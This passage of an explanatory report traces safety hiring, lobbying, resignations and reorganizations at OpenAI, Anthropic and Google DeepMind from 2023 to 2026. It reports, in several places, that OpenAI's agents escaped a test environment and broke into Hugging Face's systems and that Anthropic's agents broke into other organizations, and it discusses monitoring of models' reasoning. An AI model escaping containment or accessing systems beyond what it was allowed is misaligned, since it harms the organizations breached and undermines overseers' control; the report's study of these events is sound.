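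Safety incidents also created work for lobbyists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then lobbied in the third quarter on cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

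OpenAI gave two main reasons for expanding its global affairs team. Anna Makanju, its vice-president of government affairs, said the company wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity and was not trying to "quash regulations." Robinson said senior officials wanted to talk to OpenAI, but "there was nobody who could pick up the phone."

Robinson's account is easier to check than Makanju's statement about motives. OpenAI did have very few policy staff for a product used by 100 million people, and governments were asking for meetings. OpenAI's position on the EU law shows that the company sometimes used its new staff to argue for lighter legal obligations on itself.

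Critics saw the hiring as an effort to prevent regulation. The Center for AI Policy agreed that companies should have a say in the rules, but argued that large technology companies had opposed all mandatory safeguards instead of trying to improve them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in July 2026 that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

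Steinhauser's claim is too broad. POGO itself noted that some companies favor more oversight, and Anthropic spent money on a campaign to preserve state regulation. Lobbying totals cannot settle the dispute because they show the cost and subject of the lobbying, but not the company's position. A company that lists a child safety bill may support it, oppose it, or want one sentence changed.

OpenAI answered some of the criticism in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that it had given nothing to candidates or to super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) and that it supported strong safety standards. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had personally supported Leading the Future, a political group active on AI. OpenAI said it did not direct the group.

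Steinhauser also said that the companies were spending so much because Americans were demanding regulation. If he is right, the 2026 spending is a response to public attention in 2026 rather than to the 2023 surge. By then, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session, according to a count that POGO cites.

### What a mass-market company would have needed anyway

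Any company with a popular product in many countries needs people who know the local laws, answer regulators and meet officials. OpenAI had 35 such staff in June 2024, a modest four to five on average for each of the eight countries where they worked. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a company selling AI in Europe would have had to deal with the law even without the open letters and the extinction statement.

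Microsoft and Google offer a rough benchmark for OpenAI's lobbying. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million on federal lobbying every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in 2026. Its record third quarter was about half of Google's usual spending, so OpenAI could double its lobbying and still spend an ordinary amount for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

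The benchmark fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses but outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Some of the difference is explained by its disputes with the federal government over military contracts and export controls, and by its long-standing interest in policy, which led it to hire lobbyists when its revenue was still negligible.

Albergotti reported that US states considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100 of them. Ordinary commercial need does not explain that volume either. Public concern probably increased it, and each serious bill gives a company another reason to employ someone who can read it and talk to its sponsor. OpenAI's regional hires are the clearest example, since a company would have little use for a head of policy in the Southeast without so many state bills.

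## 2024: departures and dissolved teams at OpenAI

OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in the spring of 2024, ten months after announcing it, while its global affairs team was still growing. By the end of the year the company had closed a second team and lost at least 15 people who had worked on the long-term risks of AI. They included Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan.

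### The end of the Superalignment team

The departures began before the team's leaders left. William Saunders, who had spent three years on the technical staff, left early in the year. OpenAI reportedly fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April 2024. Hetzner (2024) gave the April date a month later in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, though some secondary reports put his departure in 2023.

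Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, announced his resignation on May 14, 2024, and Leike, who led the team with him, resigned within hours. On May 17, Leike explained his decision in a series of posts, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, dated Leike's resignation to May 17, probably confusing the explanation with the announcement. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research (Goldman, 2024).

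About 25 people were still on the team, and OpenAI told them it was reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn. Including its two leaders, the team had therefore grown from about 20 people in July 2023 to about 27. Leike had hoped for 30 by the end of 2023, so the team grew roughly as he had planned.

Later in May, OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations on safety decisions for all its projects. In July the company removed Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, from his senior safety role and gave his safety responsibilities to another team, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication critical of the AI industry.

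### Kokotajlo's estimate

Kokotajlo gave the only published estimate of how much of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left. He told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, August 26, 2024). He described a slow and steady loss during 2024, with "people sort of individually giving up."

Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the dangers of future, much more capable systems. His figures exclude the staff who kept ChatGPT from producing abuse or malware instructions, probably a much larger group. The 16 who remained were not a single team, and Kokotajlo said some of them had moved to other groups where they could work on similar projects.

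Later accounts overstated the claim. Fortune correctly described the fall from 30 to 16, or 47 percent, as nearly half, but The Obsolete Newsletter reported it as more than half. In October, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) applied the claim to all of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", a much wider category than the one Kokotajlo had described.

The estimate comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI four months earlier because he no longer trusted its leaders but still had friends working on AGI safety there. Goldman named eight people who had left since the May resignations: Schulman, Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo makes 13, close to the drop of 14 he estimated. The starting figure of 30 is harder to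 check, because it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety.

OpenAI did not dispute the numbers or offer its own. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

Safety staff fell more steeply as a share of OpenAI's employees than in number. Thirty people were about 4 percent of the company's 770 employees in late 2023. By October 2024 OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, and 16 people would be slightly under 1 percent of that total. Hiring elsewhere in the company accounts for much of the change, since even the original 30 would have been less than 2 percent of the larger workforce.

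### The end of the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced on October 23, 2024, that he was leaving after more than six years. OpenAI closed his team at the same time. In his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, Brundage wrote that the economic research group would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Other teams would absorb the remaining staff, and some projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage did not say in the message how many people were involved.

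In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified about its closure in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said staff had the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which reported her testimony, incorrectly dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024 as well. That team ended in May 2024.

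Brundage gave milder reasons for leaving than Leike. He wanted to be independent of the industry, and he said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much." He encouraged people to keep working there, but wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial.

Meyer suggested another possible reason. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years from testing methods and policy research to AGI alone, while new senior staff took on the rest. Chatterji took over the economists, and the global affairs executives Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane had already taken some of the policy work on current AI. This was Meyer's inference, and Brundage did not mention it in his post. It fits OpenAI's policy hiring, which increased the number of staff who deal with governments relative to researchers.

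### The promised computing power

OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its secured computing power over four years mattered to staffing because alignment researchers test their ideas by training and running large models. A team without enough computing power has little use for more researchers, and good researchers have a reason to leave.

Kahn's six sources said the Superalignment team never received close to the promised 20 percent of computing power. They said its share came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.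 The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent. One of the sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it in the last year. At 5 percent a year, about 4 percent would have been due in the ten months the team existed. If most of it was due in the last year, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without breaking its promise.

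In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to dedicate computing power to safety. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asked the company to describe the steps it was taking or else state the percentage it was actually dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI would continue to uphold the commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He did not report how much computing power OpenAI had used so far.

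The next day, Sam Altman also described the promise more broadly, posting that the 20 percent was for safety work across the entire company, as NDTV reported. The 2023 announcement had allowed other teams to use the computing power, but only for work on superintelligence. "Safety" could also cover the routine training that makes ChatGPT refuse harmful requests. Under the new wording, OpenAI could therefore meet the target with work its products needed anyway.

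Later evidence supports the team's account but doesn't include an official figure. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). According to a Tech Brew summary, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If that percentage used the same base as the promise, the team got less than half of what it was promised, even if the promise meant only 5 percent a year.

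The 2026 trial added little about how much computing power the team received. The Mendocino Voice's report of Campbell's testimony does not mention the 20 percent. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose for private gain, so the verdict does not establish the amount.

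The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could still claim to have kept the promise as it now words it. The team the promise was meant to support closed with more than three years left.

### Why they left

The public statements of departing employees are an unreliable guide to their reasons. Until May 2024, OpenAI required people who left to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused or broke it. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and that the company had never enforced it. OpenAI later promised not to enforce the agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. Because speaking out was risky before the change, silence or a polite farewell from that period means little. In his May 14 statement, for example, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was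 "both safe and beneficial" and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

Four explanations for the exits have some support. The most common one among former staff, including Leike and Saunders, is that safety was losing to products. Campbell testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. According to Meyer, staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that new employees increasingly came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier ones had come from AI research or the safety community.

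The commercial explanation for safety hiring fits the pattern of growth inside OpenAI better than a general loss of interest in safety does. Since 2022, OpenAI had greatly expanded the work that improved ChatGPT and the staff who could talk to governments. The group that shrank was the one whose research had the least immediate use to customers.

The second explanation is the aftermath of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman and then had to take him back within days. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work at OpenAI. Kahn's sources said he played no part in directing the Superalignment team from then on, and that he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five of them thought the shortage had become worse after the crisis, though one said it had existed from the start.

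The crisis also changed how safety staff saw the company's leadership. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the removal of three board members who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal." Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, testified at the 2026 trial that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. But Kokotajlo was already concerned before the crisis, and he regretted not leaving before it. Altman's firing probably sped up departures that a shortage of resources had already made likely.

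A third explanation is that people had better offers elsewhere, though this explains where they went better than why they left. Anthropic was well funded and could offer a researcher like Leike money and computing power. There is little about pay in the available accounts. Kokotajlo gave a loss of trust as his reason and risked his equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement, so money is an unlikely motive for him. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work. He had not decided whether to accept, since doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

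The fourth explanation is that OpenAI reorganized its safety work without meaning to reduce it. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for close testing of the models under development and for "harmony of safety and capabilities," and put less weight on theoretical work about distant systems. Safety researchers who move into the main research division can influence a model earlier because they work beside the people building it. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for the move seriously but granted that critics had good reason for skepticism.

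The reorganization kept some people. Not all 25 reassigned researchers should be counted as lost to safety work, and their jobs may have changed less than the loss of the team's name suggests. But at least eight AGI safety staff left over the following three months, and Campbell left after the second reorganization because no available job matched her work.

### Where they went

The table follows the 15 people named above, leaving out senior staff such as Murati whose main job was not safety.

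| Person | Left OpenAI | Next known work |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Early 2024 | Not stated; testified to the Senate |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | By mid-May 2024 | Not stated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Not stated; campaigned publicly on AI risk |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | July 2024 | Not stated |
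| John Schulman | By late August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Burda, Burns, Bills, Kirchner, Markov and Uesato | By late August 2024 | Not stated |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Independent AI policy research |
| Rosie Campbell | After the AGI Readiness team closed | Not stated |

Two of the 15 went to Anthropic, one founded a company and one left to work independently. The reports of the departures give no new employer for the other 11. Some of them probably joined Anthropic too, because it was hiring for the same skills and already employed many former OpenAI staff.

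When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's safety team grows and OpenAI's shrinks, but the number of people working on AI safety stays the same. Anyone who looked only at Anthropic might credit the growth to public concern or to the company's revenue. The error could be large. For example, if all 14 people in Kokotajlo's estimate had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up about a third of the 40 technical safety staff that the outside count of the field listed there in September 2025.

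Brundage's move reduced the number of safety and policy staff at AI companies but not the number of people in the field. The field shrinks only when someone stops doing safety work, including when a researcher stays at OpenAI but moves to an ordinary product team. It grows when a company fills the empty post with someone new to the subject.

Moves between labs can still change how much safety research gets done in ways that headcounts don't measure. A researcher who could not get enough computing power at OpenAI may achieve more at Anthropic, and the move may put pressure on OpenAI to treat its remaining staff better. The Obsolete Newsletter raised the opposite possibility, that public resignations discourage other safety-minded people from joining OpenAI and leave fewer of them there when it makes important decisions.

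## 2025 and 2026: larger teams, faster-growing companies and new departures

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all kept hiring safety staff after the 2024 departures from OpenAI. Anthropic told reporters in 2026 that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, and OpenAI advertised a safety research job paying up to $445,000 a year. Both companies were also growing quickly in every other department, and by early 2026 they advertised far more sales jobs than research jobs.

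### Google DeepMind's 2025 advertisements

In February 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for research scientists and research engineers to join its AGI Safety & Alignment team. Six months earlier, Shah had put the team's size at 30 to 50 people. Engineers would make up most of the first batch of hires, and the team did not expect to run another public round that year. As in 2022, DeepMind did not say how many posts were open, but it had dropped its London-only rule. Most of the new jobs could also be based in San Francisco or Mountain View, and perhaps in New York.

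The team was short of staff, but none of its projects lacked computing power, in contrast to the Superalignment team at OpenAI. Shah guessed that, for increases of up to 25 percent, adding staff would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of computing power. He warned that if the team grew much faster than that, an extra recruit could make it less effective, presumably because existing members have to train and manage newcomers. A safety team can therefore grow slowly even when its employer is willing to expand it.

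Shah also thought that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than DeepMind, and that OpenAI's had been about as large as DeepMind's before people began to leave. These were a competitor's guesses, though he was better placed to guess than most outsiders. The size of his own team also understates its output, because a staff count excludes outside researchers. Over the previous year, about ten team members had supervised some 50 of these researchers, who produced around 25 papers.

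The largest change in the team's plans was more work on monitoring, particularly of the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. A second job advertisement was for Applied Interpretability, a new group that would use signals from inside a model to make Google's products safer. The group would start with one existing DeepMind researcher and one recruit, who would spend about half the time on new research and the rest applying known methods. One likely task was building probes (small classifiers trained on a network's internal signals) to detect people using Google models for cyberattacks.

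The new group makes it harder to judge the companies' reasons for hiring from their interpretability work, because DeepMind's researchers had already put interpretability methods into a production model to enforce its present-day safety rules. The group's leaders said they would choose projects for their importance to AGI safety and not for commercial reasons, but an engineer doing this work serves both purposes.

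### Anthropic's safety staff and its total workforce

Anthropic published its employee numbers in October 2026, in the registration statement for its US initial public offering. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The table's 2026 revenue figure comes from the same filing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

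| Date | Anthropic's employees | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 300 | $41 million in 2023 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | $386 million in 2024 |
| September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |

Anthropic's workforce grew 3.5-fold in 2023, roughly tripled in 2024 and then grew about 2.7-fold a year. Although the growth rate fell slightly, the company added more than 4,300 people in the 21 months after the end of 2024, compared with about 215 in 2023.

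Customer demand drove much of this hiring. In September 2025, Anthropic planned to triple its staff outside the United States that year and expand its applied AI team fivefold, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). The company attributed the expansion to demand from abroad. The number of its business customers had risen from fewer than 1,000 to more than 300,000 in two years.

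The best figure for Anthropic's safety staff is "hundreds" of dedicated employees, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), published in July. Out of 5,300 employees, 200 would be 3.8 percent and 500 would be 9.4 percent, though the share in July would have been somewhat higher because the company had fewer employees then. "Hundreds" is more than the 119 that Glass.ai found in March, which fits Anthropic's complaint that the count was too low. But Anthropic gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether its alignment and interpretability teams grew or whether most of the increase was in product safety.

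The July job listings suggest that much of the new hiring was to prevent misuse. Axios counted 32 openings for people who would stop customers from using Claude for purposes such as making explosives or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted enforcement analysts for radiological and nuclear harms, chemicals and explosives, financial scams and cybercrime, at salaries in the mid-to-upper $200,000s. Analysts who investigate suspicious use of Claude work on product safety, even when the potential harm is catastrophic. If Anthropic hired one person for each opening, it would add the equivalent of more than a quarter of the safety staff Glass.ai had found.

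The first of the 88 risk factors that Anthropic's filing lists for investors is that the company's models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, according to Mint. Zvi, a newsletter writer who wants AI companies to be far more cautious, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Misbehaving models are a financial risk either way, so a company with public shareholders has a reason to employ people who can prevent the misbehavior.

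### OpenAI's reorganizations

OpenAI reorganized its safety work at least twice more after 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over the Preparedness team from Madry in July 2024, gave up the role in the spring of 2025 and became what he called an intern on a team building healthcare applications. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the change from his LinkedIn announcement, since OpenAI had not announced it. A spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders would serve one-year terms. Several teams now shared the preparedness work.

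In February 2026 OpenAI also closed the Mission Alignment team, which had taken on some of the AGI Readiness team's projects in 2024. It was the third named group concerned with the long-term effects of AI that OpenAI had closed or broken up in less than two years.

Even so, OpenAI's safety staff may not have shrunk. In December 2025 the company gave the Future of Life Institute a list of seven safety subteams and projects. In May 2026 it was advertising a job on the Preparedness team, though a year earlier it had described that team's work as spread across the company. Team names at OpenAI are therefore an unreliable guide to how many people work on safety.

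Experienced staff also kept moving between companies. Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and joined Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024, then joined Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025.

### What job postings show

Job postings are the best public evidence on how the companies divided their hiring in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, analyzed the openings in early March. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) gives the following main shares.

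| Share of open jobs | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the sales category) | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | Not given | 12% | Not given | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. DeepMind's postings reveal little about sales, because Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini.

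In the study, OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, or 3 percent of the total. That implies roughly 700 openings altogether, including about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales.

These shares are not a direct measure of safety hiring, because research includes work on making models more capable, and many safety jobs, such as Anthropic's enforcement analysts, are not research jobs. The research share can also fall while research hiring grows. For example, if a company went from 40 research openings out of 300 to 50 out of 700 a year later, its research share would fall from 13 to 7 percent.

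Denain and Hutcheson cautioned that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one posting for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none. A count on a single day is also biased, because jobs that are hard to fill stay open longer and so are more likely to be counted. Specialists in nuclear weapons are probably harder to find than salespeople, so a count of openings probably exaggerates the specialists' share of hiring.

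The counting method also matters. For *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay used Anthropic's coding tool to read the career pages of all three companies and found 708 openings in total, about as many as Epoch's figures imply for OpenAI alone. Either the companies were hiring at quite different rates on the two dates, or the two analyses counted different things.

Repeated counts reduce some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, updated on November 25, 2026. A daily record can show whether safety openings increased after a new law or an accident, and preserve listings that a company later takes down. The archive does not cover DeepMind, and it cannot show who was hired.

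Headcount may also be becoming a less reliable measure of how much safety work gets done. According to company figures reported by Mint, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. If safety researchers use such tools as heavily as their colleagues, a team of 30 in 2026 may run many more experiments than a team of 30 in 2023. But the people developing more capable models have the same tools, so this does not mean that safety work is catching up.

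### New laws and specialist jobs

In 2023, companies had few legal duties concerning catastrophic risk and relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties take staff time, and companies must meet them even when budgets are tight.

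Much of the work had begun before the laws arrived, though. Anthropic had promised to test for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers in its 2023 policy, and all three companies had published frameworks by 2024. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) argued that AI companies were building their own arms control system without any external requirement to do so. Its example was an Anthropic opening for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, which required at least five years of experience in defense against such weapons. The person hired would design tests of what Claude could do in this field and respond quickly when suspicious requests increased.

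Sofi's argument was too strong when it appeared in April 2026, because the European and Californian laws both cover catastrophic risks. But neither law requires a company to hire a chemical weapons specialist, and both leave developers much freedom over how to test. Sofi was also right that these specialists answer to a company's managers, whereas inspectors at an international body answer to governments. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore cut such jobs much more easily than a treaty organization could.

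OpenAI's Preparedness job opening of May 2026 arose instead from risks that the company's own plans would create. In October 2025, OpenAI had announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. The person hired would study the risks of AI that helps to build better AI, protect models from corrupted training data, and track how far AI systems had automated OpenAI's own research.

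IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* suggested another motive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a credible safety operation might reassure investors. The timing fits, but this is the outlet's inference, and the research plan is enough to explain the job because the description matches it closely.

### The incidents of 2026

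OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which created new work almost at once. OpenAI gave researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to its offices to investigate. METR is the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, which had helped originate the companies' safety frameworks. By early October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), though a notice did not always mean that an agent had reached confidential information. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own agents had broken into other organizations.

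Some of the jobs that followed were in communications. OpenAI advertised several posts for people to explain its safety work to the public, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. One was a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on the team that investigates misuse, who would help senior leaders, governments and the public understand what the safety work had achieved. OpenAI later took that listing down. People in these jobs may improve public understanding, but they do not reduce harm from AI systems, so counting them would overstate the size of the safety team.

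Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is more people than Glass.ai had counted working on safety in the whole company, and about 3 percent of Anthropic's September workforce. The transfer would not appear in job postings. It also falls partly outside the usual definition of safety staff, because reliability and privacy work protects customers from ordinary failures as well as from misbehaving AI. Managers can move the engineers back when they decide the emergency has passed.

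OpenAI said in October that it was finalizing contracts with independent assessors, who would do some of the new work inside the company. If the arrangement lasts, safety work at OpenAI could increase without any change in its own headcount.

### Resignations

Several safety researchers left the companies in 2026 and criticized them in public. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI early in the year. In September Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Zvi thinks his resignation made others willing to speak.

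David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in late September is the departure most relevant to staffing. He had been its head of policy planning, and later led the writing of its safety reports on 12 major launches and of its current Preparedness Framework. He had joined in spring 2023 and, after about three and a half years, was already among the company's longest-serving employees.

Robinson complained in The Atlantic about the kind of people OpenAI hired. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct."

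Anthropic's weapons specialists only partly answer the criticism. They know how an attacker might use a model, but Robinson was asking for people who know how to run a dangerous operation without accidents. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of this kind, since no outside attacker was involved.

Robinson also doubted that more staff would solve alignment. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that it was a science problem that nobody yet knew how to solve, however hard they tried. Zvi, who thinks extinction much more likely than Robinson does, quoted him approvingly but argued that even the careful culture Robinson wanted would not be enough for systems more capable than people. On either view, headcount shows how much effort a company is making but very little about whether that effort is working.

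### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff members, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

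Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. DeepMind's team had made this kind of monitoring a priority in 2025.

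Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve this kind of monitoring. He said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

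OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed with the three researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should keep its models open to monitoring. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which does not specify what the researchers shared or with whom.

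The two accounts conflict on motive, and the public evidence can't settle which is right. Korbak could have had the job of talking to an outside investigator and still have broken a rule about what to share, so his description of his duties does not disprove OpenAI's account. But the company has withheld the details that would support its account, and it dismissed people who had helped to investigate its most embarrassing accident. If OpenAI signs the contracts with outside assessors and gives them real access, Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR will look less justified.

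The loss of three people is small compared with the 14 Kokotajlo estimated for 2024, but it could still affect recruitment. OpenAI needs people who understand outside auditing and would have to assure them that they will not lose their jobs for cooperating with auditors.

### Comparison with 2023

In 2023 OpenAI announced new teams with broad aims and hoped to attract machine-learning researchers who had never worked on safety. Job openings in 2026 were narrower. Anthropic wanted people with experience of explosives or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI wanted a specialist in self-improving AI. One would expect this once companies have frameworks that list particular dangers, because someone has to cover each one.

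The order of events differs from case to case.

| Hiring | First evidence | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's alignment and interpretability jobs | February 2025 | A safety team since 2016; a safety framework in 2024 | EU duties from August 2025 |
| Anthropic's weapons specialists | By April 2026 | Its own policy in 2023; EU and Californian laws; rapid revenue growth | Disclosure of its break-ins in July 2026 |
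| OpenAI's researcher on self-improving AI | May 2026 | Its October 2025 plan to automate research | Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's safety communications jobs | August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Robinson's resignation |

Earlier plans seem to best explain DeepMind's hiring, since its team had grown steadily before any of the laws applied. Anthropic's weapons jobs followed from its own policy, though by 2026 the company also had the revenue to pay for them, and laws made the work harder to abandon. Only OpenAI's communications jobs clearly followed incidents. The sales jobs followed revenue, which probably also set the overall pace of hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic.

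Public attention is the hardest of these influences to assess, because it never fell back to its level before ChatGPT. Many people were worried about AI throughout 2025 and 2026, so the dates of safety job advertisements alone cannot rule out the influence of public attention on hiring. Its effect on the supply of staff may have changed, however. In 2023 Leike welcomed the alarm because it drew researchers towards OpenAI's safety work, but in 2026 some of the best-known people raising the alarm had just left.

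## How much growth would have happened without the 2023 surge

Estimates of how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have hired for safety without the alarm of 2023 depend heavily on the baseline. The baseline could be the earlier growth of their safety teams, the growth of the rest of each company, or the record of companies that faced the same attention and built no such teams.

### Google DeepMind's AGI safety team

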